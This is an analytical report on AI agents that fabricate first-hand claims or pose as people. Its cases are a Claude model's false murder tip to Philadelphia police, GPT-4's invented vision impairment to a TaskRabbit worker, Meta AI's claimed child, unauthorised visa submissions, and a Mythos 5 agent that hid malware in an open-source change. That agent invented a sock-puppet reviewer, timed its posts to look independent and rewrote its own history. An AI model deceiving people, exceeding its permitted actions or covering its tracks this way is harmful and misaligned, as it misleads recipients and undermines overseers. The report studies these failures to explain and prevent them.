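# AI agents that pose as people with first-hand knowledge

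## What counts as a false claim of first-hand knowledge

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description" on a web form where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model had not seen anyone. ABC News reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) that Anthropic was running an automated test on randomly selected web pages, including the one with the form.

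An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it browse, fill in forms, post and send mail over many steps. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it instructions, which in the Philadelphia case was Anthropic. Some agents also have a user, the person they are doing a task for. A recipient is anyone else who gets a message from an agent, such as the Philadelphia police. A submission is whatever the agent sends a recipient, such as a tip, a comment, a review, an email or a change to a program's code. The agent's persona is the identity it presents, including name, background and experience. A persona can contain very little. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model left the name field empty and supplied only a claimed memory.

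A claim of first-hand knowledge is a statement whose value as evidence depends on the speaker having seen, done or lived through something. "I was in the pharmacy at nine and the lights were off" is an example. The statement "The pharmacy closes at nine" doesn't qualify, since anybody can look it up and it hardly matters who says it.

### Three falsehoods

The sentence about the description can mislead about being human, about standing, and about the content, and it helps to take these apart.

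By writing "I recall seeing" on a form meant for members of the public, the model implied that it was a person, though it never said so. It also had no standing in this case. Standing means having been there or, for other kinds of claim, being qualified by something like a nurse's training, an engineer's years on a system or a patient's illness. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) carries a statement in which the police objected to fabricated information presented "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". Their objection covers two separate false claims, that the sender was a person and that it knew about the homicide.

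The content of the claim is closer to empty than to false. Anthropic pointed out that the web page didn't describe the perpetrator, so there was no description for anyone to match. The claim might even be true of somebody, since many different people walk down most streets.

Each falsehood can occur without the other two, as the invented examples below show. The last two examples differ only in what the agent did before sending the same message.

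| What the agent sends, and what happened | Being human | Standing | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm a nurse on this ward. The maker recalled that pump in March." The recall is real and public. | false | false | true |
| "I went through your server log. The disk failed on Tuesday." The agent did read the log, correctly, but signs with a human name and job. | false | true | true |
| "I'm an AI agent. I ran your tests and two fail." It never ran them, though two do fail. | true | false | true |
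| "I'm an AI agent. I ran your tests and two fail." It ran them and misread the output. | true | true | false |

The invented nurse is the difficult case for a recipient, because one true fact can make the rest of an invented witness's account more believable. A hospital that looks up the recall will find it, and may then be more willing to believe the nurse's next sentence, which reports two injured patients.

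The last two rows also show that an AI agent can have a kind of first-hand knowledge. If it ran the tests, it has better access to the result than the person it is writing to. A claim of first-hand knowledge is false when the agent did not have the access it claims, so the fact that an AI wrote the claim is not enough to show that it is false.

### Why recipients give such claims special weight

Nobody has the time or means to check everything personally. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes this point from the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote in 1985 about how much each of us depends on the testimony and expertise of others. We depend even more on eyewitnesses, because we often have no other way to learn what happened.

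The recipient can reasonably depend on the speaker for three reasons. The speaker had access to the fact. The recipient can question the speaker, for example about where they stood and how good the light was, and compare the answers with other evidence. The speaker can also be held to account, which discourages people with nothing to report from speaking.

Philosophers disagree about why testimony gives us reason to believe something. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), treated it as evidence like any other, which we rely on because we have found that witnesses' reports usually agree with the facts. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), objected that this leaves out the speaker's part. He argued that someone who tells you something gives you their word and takes responsibility for its truth, and that you believe the person as well as treating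 their words as evidence.

An invented witness fails on both accounts. A hypothetical case shows why it fails on Hume's. A detective puts the chance that a red van stood outside a house at one in five, or odds of 1 to 4. Genuine witnesses are five times as likely to report a van when there was one as when there was not, so one such report raises the odds to 5 to 4, a chance of about 56 per cent. An agent that would have produced the same sentence with or without a van should leave the odds unchanged. So should an agent that took the van from a newspaper the detective has already read, even if the van was real, because treating its report as a second sighting would count the newspaper twice.

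On Moran's account, the problem is that the persona cannot give its word. The operator may be held responsible for the submission but did not offer itself as a witness.

A partial reply comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified when a reliable process produced it. Marchal and colleagues point to this view and note that it doesn't require an AI system to understand truth, as long as its outputs track it. That seems right for the server log, where the agent's output depends on what is in the file. It doesn't justify the claimed sighting in Philadelphia, because no process connected the agent's statement to anything on the street.

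When an AI persona reports something that neither it nor anyone behind it witnessed, it always lacks access to the event. Questioning is still partly possible. An agent with a working email address can answer follow-up questions, and a good model will answer them fluently, but it produces those answers the same way it produced the first message. A human liar has to fit the story to a life that left traces, such as phone records, a job and neighbours, while a persona has no such life to contradict it. The Philadelphia tip ended with a request to be contacted, but Bot Mutiny noted that the contact fields were empty, so there was no one to question. A persona also can't be held accountable at all.

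Anonymous human tips have some of these weaknesses too. Staff who accept them on a tip line have already given up most of their power to question the source or hold anyone to account, and rely only on the source having had first-hand access to what the tip describes. The fabricated tip came from a source without that access.

### Two early cases

AI systems made such claims before agents were widely used. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a summary of a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. In the test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had the model reason in writing, and it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", adding that it should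 make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it was not a robot and had "a vision impairment that makes it hard for me to see the images", and the worker supplied the answer.

In this case, the model explicitly and falsely says it is human. It also falsely claims the standing of someone who lives with an impairment. That claim is partly true, since the model could not solve the puzzle.

The other case came in April 2024, in a private Facebook group for parents in New York. A mother asked what experience other families had of the city's gifted programmes with a child who was both gifted and disabled. Meta AI, an assistant that Facebook's owner had added to such groups, replied that it had a child like that in one of the programmes and recommended a particular school. When group members challenged this, it apologised and wrote that it was a language model without experiences or children.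 The Associated Press reported the exchange and Meta's explanation that the assistant would answer when someone called on it or when a question had gone an hour without a reply.

The reply appeared under the name Meta AI, so anyone who read the name knew that no parent had written it. A label like this corrects the implied claim to be human, but not any other false claims. The reply's claim to speak from a parent's experience was entirely false, even though the school may well be good for such children.

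### How a model comes to write "I saw"

A language model produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. It learned what is likely from a huge amount of writing, nearly all of it by people. Further training made it an assistant that follows instructions and usually describes itself as an AI when asked.

When an agent fills in a tip form, its software gives the model its instructions, the text of the page and the list of fields. The model generates a value for each field, and the software enters the values and submits the form. In human writing, an appeal for witnesses is followed by a witness's account, usually in the first person and often a little vague, so "I recall seeing" is a plausible continuation. Unless someone has built in a check, nothing compares that sentence with any record of what the agent has seen. For the same reason, a model replying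 in a parents' group is likely to write as a parent.

The training that makes a model describe itself as an AI works against such claims. It may work less well on a form than in a chat, because on a form no one has asked the model what it is, but this is a general conjecture. Generating text piece by piece also doesn't rule out a more deliberate false claim. GPT-4 generated its message to the worker this way, after writing a plan to hide what it was.

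### Lie or fabrication

Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. A fabrication is a statement that someone or something made up without a source, regardless of what the speaker believes or intends.

Whether a language model can have the state of mind that lying requires is in dispute. Marchal and colleagues cite philosophers who deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions in the way humans do. If they are right, neither the Philadelphia tip nor the claim of a vision impairment was a lie. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, instead uses Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The term fits the tip fairly well but fits the CAPTCHA case badly, because there the model's written reasoning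 was about the truth and how to keep it from the worker. Even if that reasoning doesn't reflect a belief, it played the role that an intention to deceive plays in a person.

Anthropic says that Claude seems to have been "producing example content" when it wrote the tip and was not "trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal", but that further analysis might change this view. Anthropic is judging its own model, but the explanation is plausible because the test required the model to make up tasks for web pages and carry them out. It explains why Claude wrote the tip better than why Claude sent it. Text sent through a live police form no longer works as an example, because the people reading it have no way to know that it was meant as one.

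Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts the tip in the category "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have", which would apply even if the tip were true. The police objected instead to the agent falsely claiming to be a witness, and both complaints are fair.

For a recipient, "fabrication" is the better word in all these cases because it can be established without settling anything about the model's mind. Marchal and colleagues set aside the dispute about belief on similar grounds, arguing that the effect of such systems on people and other agents is what matters for ethics and safety. The distinction still matters to an operator, because a model that hides that it is an AI in order to complete a task needs a different fix from one that fills in every blank field. It is a separate question what a court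 would count as knowing that a statement is false.

### Four situations behind the same words

"I saw a man run from the house" can reach a recipient in four quite different ways.

The operator may have ordered the persona. When a firm tells its agent to post reviews as a satisfied customer, the agent is carrying out a falsehood that the firm chose.

The operator may not have clearly prohibited the false claim. On the published facts, the Philadelphia test is such a case. Anthropic had ruled out logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and destructive submissions, but by its own account, quoted by ABC News, the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". One could argue that the rules covered a false murder tip because it is destructive, but a prohibition that depends on that argument is not a clear one.

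The model may have adopted a persona that nobody asked for and the job didn't need. For example, an agent sent to report a software bug might introduce itself as an engineer with ten years on the product. Meta AI's claim to have a child seems to fit here, since it could have answered the question about schools as an assistant. The CAPTCHA case probably does too, because OpenAI's summary doesn't mention an instruction to pose as a person. The distinction between an unasked persona and one that the operator left room for is unclear, and people will classify the same case differently. In the Philadelphia case, for example, nobody asked the agent to pose as a witness, but the operator did ask for made-up tasks on whatever page came up.

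Finally, the agent may be truthfully relaying what a real user saw. Someone watches a man run from a house, tells their agent about it and asks it to fill in the police form. The agent writes "I saw", and the "I" is the user. Court interpreters also speak in the first person for a witness, and nobody takes them to have been at the scene. The user really saw the event, and can answer questions and stand behind the account. People who write poorly in the local language, or who find official forms hard to manage, have good reason to file a tip this way. This is legitimate, however polished the prose, unless the agent adds to the story. If the user mentioned only a man and the agent added a grey jacket because witness statements often describe clothing, the agent fabricated that detail, even if the rest of the tip is honest.

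The recipient sees only the submission, which may be word for word the same in all four situations. The evidence that distinguishes them is mostly in the transcript, the stored record of what the agent was told, reasoned and did, which the operator usually holds. A recipient who screens for machine-written text instead faces two kinds of error. One is a false positive, in which the screen flags a genuine human submission as AI-written. The other occurs with a relayed tip, when the screen correctly detects AI writing but the recipient wrongly concludes that the witness is invented. How often a flagged submission is actually fabricated depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all submissions that an AI fabricated. When that share is small, even a fairly accurate screen can flag more honest witnesses than invented ones.

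## Reconstructing the false murder tip sent to Philadelphia police

Most of what the public knows about the Philadelphia tip comes from Anthropic's report on unintended model actions, published on Friday 9 October 2026, and a statement from the Philadelphia Police Department, which news organisations quoted at length. The police issued their statement first, when Anthropic was still planning to publish its report that Friday, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

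Anthropic left the organisations' names and some details of each case out of its report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly at their request. The police did not know the tip existed until Anthropic told them, so they could describe only what had reached their website and what the company had said.

### The task and its rules

Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". For each page, the model came up with something a visitor might do there and did it. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the police department launched to collect tips about unsolved homicides. The page was about one killing and had a form for people who knew something about it. Apart from reading, sending a tip is about the only thing a visitor can do on such a page.

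Anthropic's instructions had no general rule against submitting forms. They banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but a tip form needs no login, account or payment, and a tipster can stay anonymous. The agent could therefore reach the submit button without breaking any of these bans.

The ban on submitting anything destructive is harder to apply. The headline of Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) implies that the model disobeyed, while Anthropic describes a gap in the instructions. Programmers generally call an action destructive when it deletes or overwrites something, and a tip only adds a record. Most other people would probably agree that a false lead in a murder case is destructive. The instruction works only if the model interprets "destructive" as its author intended.

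Choosing pages at random made this worse. An operator who sends an agent to a known site can look at it first and write rules for it. Here nobody had picked the police page, so one short list of rules had to work for every page that might come up, including those where courts, crisis lines and benefits offices take messages from the public.

Claude left the name and contact fields blank, and the website accepted the form anyway. The simplest explanation for the blanks is Anthropic's instruction not to enter personal data, though many human tipsters leave those fields blank too. A rule that would protect privacy on most sites may therefore have helped make the tip look like it came from a witness who was afraid to give a name.

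### The text, phrase by phrase

The tip is three sentences long. The published versions replace the street name with a bracketed note and differ by one word. ABC News has "during that same time period" and Bot Mutiny has "during that time period", although both were quoting Anthropic's report. The difference doesn't matter here, but anyone who needs the exact wording would do better to ask for the copy in the police records.

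The tip opens with "I may have information regarding this case". The case came from the page, and the next two sentences contain nothing new to someone who had read it.

The model invented the memory in "I recall seeing someone", since it had only its instructions, the page and its training to draw on. Novaknown calls the tip a made-up eyewitness account, but the supposed witness claims only to have seen a person in the area, not the killing. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), an article on a site that AI models write, compared the wording of the two documents and found "eyewitness" in neither.

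The sighting was invented, whichever way "matching the description" is read. The phrase most naturally refers to the killer, and that claim cannot be true because the page had no description of the killer. It could instead refer to the victim, since appeals normally include something about the victim, and the sighting would then be at least possible. But a witness who meant that would usually write "I recall seeing the victim."

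The next words are "in the area around", followed by the name of the street. The street is the only specific detail in the tip, and the model took it from the page.

The tip uses the phrase "during that same time period" but never gives a time. A page about a homicide would normally include a date, so the model was probably referring to that date, but Anthropic's bracketed note confirms only that the model took the street from the page.

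The last sentence asks the police to get in touch "if this information is relevant", which the blank contact fields made impossible.

Without the material from the page, the tip contains only a claim that someone saw a person. It omits the person's clothing, age and direction of travel, the time of the sighting, and the witness's reason for being there. This makes it a weak false lead. Invented details such as a grey car and half a number plate would have given an investigator something to follow up.

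### From the tip to the report

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 8 October | Anthropic and the police meet | 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Accounts differ slightly on when the police found out. The department gives 7 October. Anthropic says in a note at the end of its report that it shared the finding on 8 October, and *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) gives the same date. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, offers a likely explanation: Anthropic notified the department on the Wednesday and met with it the next day. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026), a Philadelphia Inquirer story, also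 reports a meeting. Anthropic may be counting from the day it went through the details.

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell anyone in Philadelphia. The police grouped these two delays together, though the delays had different causes. If the police meant the whole 81 days, the total was closer to three months than two.

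Anthropic's explanation covers only the nine days. It says it told the department as soon as it finished its technical review. It was also dealing with several other cases, some involving federal agencies, and needed to be sure what its model had sent and to whom. Still, it is hard to see why a warning about a three-sentence tip had to wait for a full review. A phone call on 29 September asking the department not to act on the tip, with details to follow, would have been enough to protect the investigation.

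The 72 days are the larger and more worrying part of the delay. Anthropic eventually found the tip in its own test logs, according to Novaknown, so the evidence had presumably been there since the night of 18 July.

Anthropic was searching its transcripts that summer for a different kind of incident. Claude models had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission in four known cases, and the company was following these up. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

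It isn't clear whether the Philadelphia transcript was in that collection. Even if it was, a search for break-ins would probably not have flagged it, because the tip was sent through a form that anyone could fill in. Anthropic published those results 53 days after the tip was sent and found the tip 19 days after that.

### What happened at the police end

The police department said its system flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators. According to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police checked the website's tip records after Anthropic called, found the submission and confirmed that it had been marked as spam.

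Novaknown, a weaker source than the Associated Press, reports instead that the tip went into the police records as usual but the email announcing it went to spam. Unlike a filter on the website, which checks the tip itself, an email filter checks the website's automatic message and may reject it for reasons unrelated to what the tipster wrote. If that is what happened, emails about real tips could have gone to spam too.

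ABC News reported that officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so there is no basis for saying that the filter detected a machine or a lie. The blank fields, the late hour or the address of the computer that sent the form may have triggered it, or there may have been no particular reason. A tip from a real neighbour with the same three sentences might also have gone to spam.

According to Landymore, the department said that it treats tips as potential leads, not as facts, that it has procedures for vetting them, and that "those PPD safeguards limited the impact of this incident". The filter did limit the impact, if only by luck, but the incident is little evidence of how well the vetting works, because the tip never reached an investigator. A detective would probably have quickly set aside an anonymous sighting that offered nothing to follow up, though this is a guess.

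### How far the two accounts agree

| | Philadelphia police | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Give no name | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Text of the tip | Describe it as coming from someone who might have information | Prints it without the street name |
| Date of notice | 7 October | 8 October |
| Main fault | Fabricated information in the guise of a person's knowledge, then slow detection and reporting | A sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted |
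| Effect | Limited by police safeguards, but still serious | Minimal for all the cases in the report |
| Reason for the tip | Offer none | Claude seems to have been producing example content |

No one disputes that an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a real homicide through the public form during a test, or that no investigator acted on it.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the police account came from Anthropic. The Stochastic Parrot notes that the police statement attributes the dates of 18 July and 28 September to the company. The police can independently confirm that the submission was on their system and was marked as spam, and they found no sign of a breach. Anthropic is the only source for the task, the instructions and the discovery, even where the police statement repeats its account.

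Anthropic is still fairly believable on those points, since it volunteered an embarrassing story that the police had missed and might never have found. Its explanation that the model was only producing examples deserves more caution, because it serves the company's interests and outsiders can't check it without the transcript.

Anthropic also gives more weight to the outcome than the police do. The police say that their safeguards "do not diminish the seriousness" of the fabrication, so they consider the tip serious even though nobody read it.

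Neither has said publicly which homicide it was. That may be for good reason, since naming the case would draw attention to a family that had no part in this. But without the name, outsiders can't look up the page and check that it had no description of a suspect.

### The visa applications

Anthropic's category of sensitive submissions included another incident besides the tip. The Associated Press reported that a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. Anthropic did not name the website.

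It was very likely the US State Department's. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a State Department official who said that Anthropic had contacted the department on Thursday, 8 October. According to the official, one of the company's models had submitted 19 applications for non-immigrant visas in August and one in May, through the public form on the department's website. The department had processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems.

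So the May application went unreported for at least 130 days, much longer than the tip did. The August batch is also evidence that the problem in May didn't lead anyone to stop the agents in time. According to the government, Anthropic discovered all of this only in late September.

Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, adds that the applications were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load. A practice environment is a copy or imitation of a website where an agent can act without consequences. If Cross is right, the agents were supposed to use a copy but ended up on the real site. The State Department official's account, as Curi and colleagues report it, doesn't include this detail, so it needs confirmation.

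The visa form submissions are less similar to the tip than their shared category suggests. Anthropic had sent the agent in the Philadelphia case to real websites, and no rule clearly prohibited it from submitting the form. The Associated Press's description of the visa case implies that the model went past a limit.

It is also uncertain whether the applications contained claims of first-hand knowledge. A visa application consists largely of applicants' statements about themselves, such as where they have lived and why they are travelling. An agent that invents an applicant makes up all of these statements, though it may have claimed hardly anything if it submitted a mostly empty form.

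### Why Anthropic rates these cases as less severe

Anthropic considers the behaviours in its October report "significantly less severe from an alignment and security perspective" than the incidents it disclosed on 30 July and 9 September. Alignment here means whether a model is trying to do what its developers want.

The security part of that judgement is easy to accept for the Philadelphia and State Department forms, because they were open to anyone. In each of the four earlier incidents, which prompted the big transcript scan, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. Anthropic also says that the October cases did little harm in practice and that it knows of none that involved customers' data.

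The comparison is less one-sided if we consider what the models had been led to expect. All four break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks what it believes is a practice target is doing its assigned task. The Philadelphia assignment was to use webpages picked from the live web, so a mistaken connection can't explain why the tip reached a real police department.

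Anthropic describes most of the October behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude met an obstacle and worked around it when it should have stopped. Some cases fit this description very well, including one in Bot Mutiny in which Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website, found a flaw in a script there, and used it to run commands on the university's server. The visa forms may also fit, if the obstacle was a missing practice site.

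The tip doesn't fit this pattern, because nothing on the police page blocked Claude and it finished the task at the first attempt. Anthropic says "most", so it may well regard the tip as an exception, and its separate explanation about example content suggests that it does. The mismatch still matters to anyone who uses the October report as a guide to the risk, because a model that learned to stop at every obstacle could still have sent the tip.

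The ranking also leaves out most of what upset the police. Judged by access to systems, a false statement on a public form ranks near the bottom, even if it is about a murder. The tip had little effect partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not run, and nobody has explained why the filter treated the tip as spam.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force that President Trump had set up days earlier, used harsher language, describing the incidents Anthropic reported to it as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It said it would not tolerate delayed notification, though Curi and colleagues noted that it did not specify any penalties. Fraud normally implies an intention to deceive, and Anthropic doubts there was one behind the tip.

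### Statements after October

In their statement, the police asked Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards so that its systems could not affect the city "without the city's knowledge". In the report that followed, Anthropic announced changes, including switching off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

Coverage in December added little. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (5 December 2026) recounts the October events without any new statement from the police, the city or the company. It does specify that different models were behind the tip and the visa applications. It still doesn't give the reason for the spam flag, which the police are best placed to find out.

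### The facts to collect

Someone reconstructing a similar case needs six things, and will usually have to ask both the operator and the recipient for them.

- The task, in the operator's own words, and how the agent came to be on that particular site.
- The complete instructions, since a summary written afterwards may leave out a sentence that changes how the rest reads.
- The page as it was when the agent saw it. In Philadelphia, "matching the description" sounds unremarkable until someone checks the page for a description.
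- The submission exactly as it arrived, including the fields that the agent left blank. The recipient's copy is the best one.
- The reasoning record, meaning whatever the model wrote for itself before it filled in the form. The operator normally holds this, and it may show whether the model treated the form as an exercise.
- The route after receipt: which filters handled the submission and why, who read it, what they did about it, and whether a copy is still in a file where someone could later mistake it for a real tip.

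## Finding out why an agent posed as a person

An agent may write "I reviewed the code myself" under an invented human name for different reasons, and an operator who guesses the reason wrong will fix the wrong thing. The operator's instructions may have given the agent a human persona. The task may be worded so loosely that it doesn't rule out a persona, as in the web-page test behind the Philadelphia tip. The goal may be so hard to reach honestly that the agent turns to deception. Or the agent may treat its setting as fictional and the people it writes to as characters.

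Several of these causes can apply at once. An agent with an impossible goal might fail without posing as a person if its instructions clearly banned impersonation, and a gap in the instructions might never lead to impersonation if the task is easy. So it usually makes more sense to ask how much each cause contributed than to look for a single one.

| Possible cause | What to look for in the transcript | What to change in a rerun |
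| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona in the instructions | A name, job or life history that the operator supplied | Remove the persona, or let the agent say what it is |
| Loosely worded task | No rule about false identities, and little or no reasoning about the choice | Add the rule |
| Hard goal | Honest attempts first, with the persona appearing after they fail | Make the task solvable by permitted means |
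| Setting taken for fiction | Remarks about a simulation or an exercise before the false claim | Add clear evidence that the people are real |

In a rerun, an investigator starts the same model again on the same task, or from some point in the stored transcript, and changes one thing. A model's behavior varies by chance, so a single rerun shows very little. Suppose an agent invents a colleague in 16 of 20 reruns with the original instructions, and in 2 of 20 when the instructions also ban false identities. The missing ban was then a large part of the cause, which it would not be if the second figure were 15.

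### The developers who vouched for a code change

The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests new AI models. In a cybersecurity challenge from 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do.

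AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

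Mythos 5 posed as a person in about one run in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Internet access alone therefore can't explain the behaviour. But the gap between the models is less certain than it looks, because the runs weren't fully independent. Some agents reused accounts and notes that agents in other runs had left online.

*UK Cyber Test* (Gooding, 2026) describes the worst run, which lasted 34.5 hours. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for terms from the fictional scenario, and coincidental matches led it to two real developers and a project unconnected with the test. It wrongly concluded that getting its own code into that project would get it into the simulated network.

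The project was myNetwork, an open-source program. Anyone can read its code and propose changes on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and a maintainer decides which to accept. The agent used an account called miraholt31 to propose a bug fix that hid malicious code.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned on the project's page that the change contained hidden malware. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to help with. The agent, posting as miraholt31, denied that the change contained malware. It then opened a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany named Lena Brandt, and used it to agree that the change was clean. Reuters (2026) interviewed Demir and corroborated his account with archived messages and emails.

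According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the Brandt account claimed to belong to a myNetwork user who had done a separate review and thought the update would be useful. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which the second account writes "I reviewed the code myself" and the first thanks it for "the independent verification".

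So the persona claimed to be an engineer, to use the program, to have examined the change and to have no connection with its author. The claim to know the code was the closest to being true, because the agent had written the malicious part and had better access to it than anyone else in the discussion. But it was not independent. A second reviewer is useful because that person might disagree with the first, and the Brandt account was never going to disagree.

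The agent also decided to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". AISI labels that line as summarised reasoning, so the wording may not be the model's own. Still, this looks much more deliberate than the Philadelphia tip, because the agent chose the timing to mislead a particular reader.

The two accounts nearly persuaded Demir, who told Reuters that their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it, and stuck to his warning. The maintainer eventually agreed and rejected the change "for security reasons". Demir had assumed he was arguing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me", and only learned later from AISI that it was an AI.

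### How the agent changed its record

After Demir's warning, the agent edited earlier posts, rewrote the history of its code changes and described the malicious code as an accidental leftover from private testing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that the agent inserted a new malicious version while publicly claiming to have fixed a mistake. It also considered starting again under a new identity.

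This makes a simple accident hard to believe. An agent that had merely drifted into a human voice could easily have backed down when Demir challenged it, as Meta AI did in the parents' group. The Mythos 5 agent instead invented more people and more history.

It also matters for anyone collecting evidence, because someone who opened the discussion a day later would have seen a tidier version than the one Demir answered. Archived copies and notification emails preserve what people saw at the time, and they come from someone other than the agent. The transcript contains the edits, but in this case AISI held it, so neither Demir nor the maintainer could have consulted it during the argument.

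Besides using false identities to deceive the people in this discussion, the agent sent the developers messages and files under invented names, although AISI couldn't establish whether the developers opened them. In a different run, an agent whose GitHub account had been suspended appealed while posing as a human.

### What pushed the agent beyond the test

AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone and never gave it a human persona. The remaining possible explanations are the wording and difficulty of the task, and what the agent believed about its surroundings.

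Bruce Schneier, a security writer, attributes the behavior mainly to the wording of the prompt, which AISI published in full. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he concluded from the prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them, like a genie granting a wish too literally. One of his readers quoted a line from it that told the agent not to give up if its first approach failed. AISI partly agrees. It had not specifically prohibited social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and it says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such a rule.

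The loophole account has some merit, but it is strange to expect instructions to cover this case. A person hired to break into a practice network would hardly need a written rule against deceiving a student in Texas. The account also implies that a clear rule would have solved the problem, and there is some evidence on that from the same model.

In its September assessment of other incidents, Anthropic (2026) reran parts of a transcript in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Without a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since. A missing rule therefore matters a good deal, but an agent given a rule at the start of a 34-hour run may stop following it before the end.

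The task's difficulty probably contributed too. AISI was comparing an easier and a harder version of the challenge, and some agents on the harder version received the prompt for the easier one by mistake. Gooding reports that, in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, this error put the intended starting point off limits. An agent that followed the prompt therefore had no permitted way to succeed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" problem-solving.

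But AISI also saw agents go out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. Knowing how often each model received that prompt would be useful, since a model that got more of the broken tasks would look worse for that reason alone.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. That is a fair criticism of the test. The setup explains how an agent could reach GitHub, but it does much less to explain why the agent invented Lena Brandt there, since most runs had the same access and produced nothing similar.

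### Whether it thought the developers were real

At one point the agent reasoned that it was probably in 2026 and that "GitHub is genuinely real". iTnews reports that it still appears to have concluded that the two developers were part of the exercise. These ideas are compatible, because testers could set up accounts for fictional developers on a real website. In August, AISI described its evidence as mixed and said it couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

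By October, AISI (2026) was treating alignment failures as one of the causes, alongside its own security mistakes. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation, watched what Mythos 5 did and asked it about the limits of its task. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

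The second result is evidence against the idea that the agent posed as a person because it believed the situation was fictional. If that were the reason, it should have held back whenever it judged the people to be real. A milder reading is that the direct question made the model consider whether the people were real, which it hadn't been doing while it worked. That would be carelessness rather than pretence, but the student at the other end would be no better off.

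Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their own experiments were simulations, so a model that called the targets simulated happened to be right, and they could fault only its reasons for saying so.

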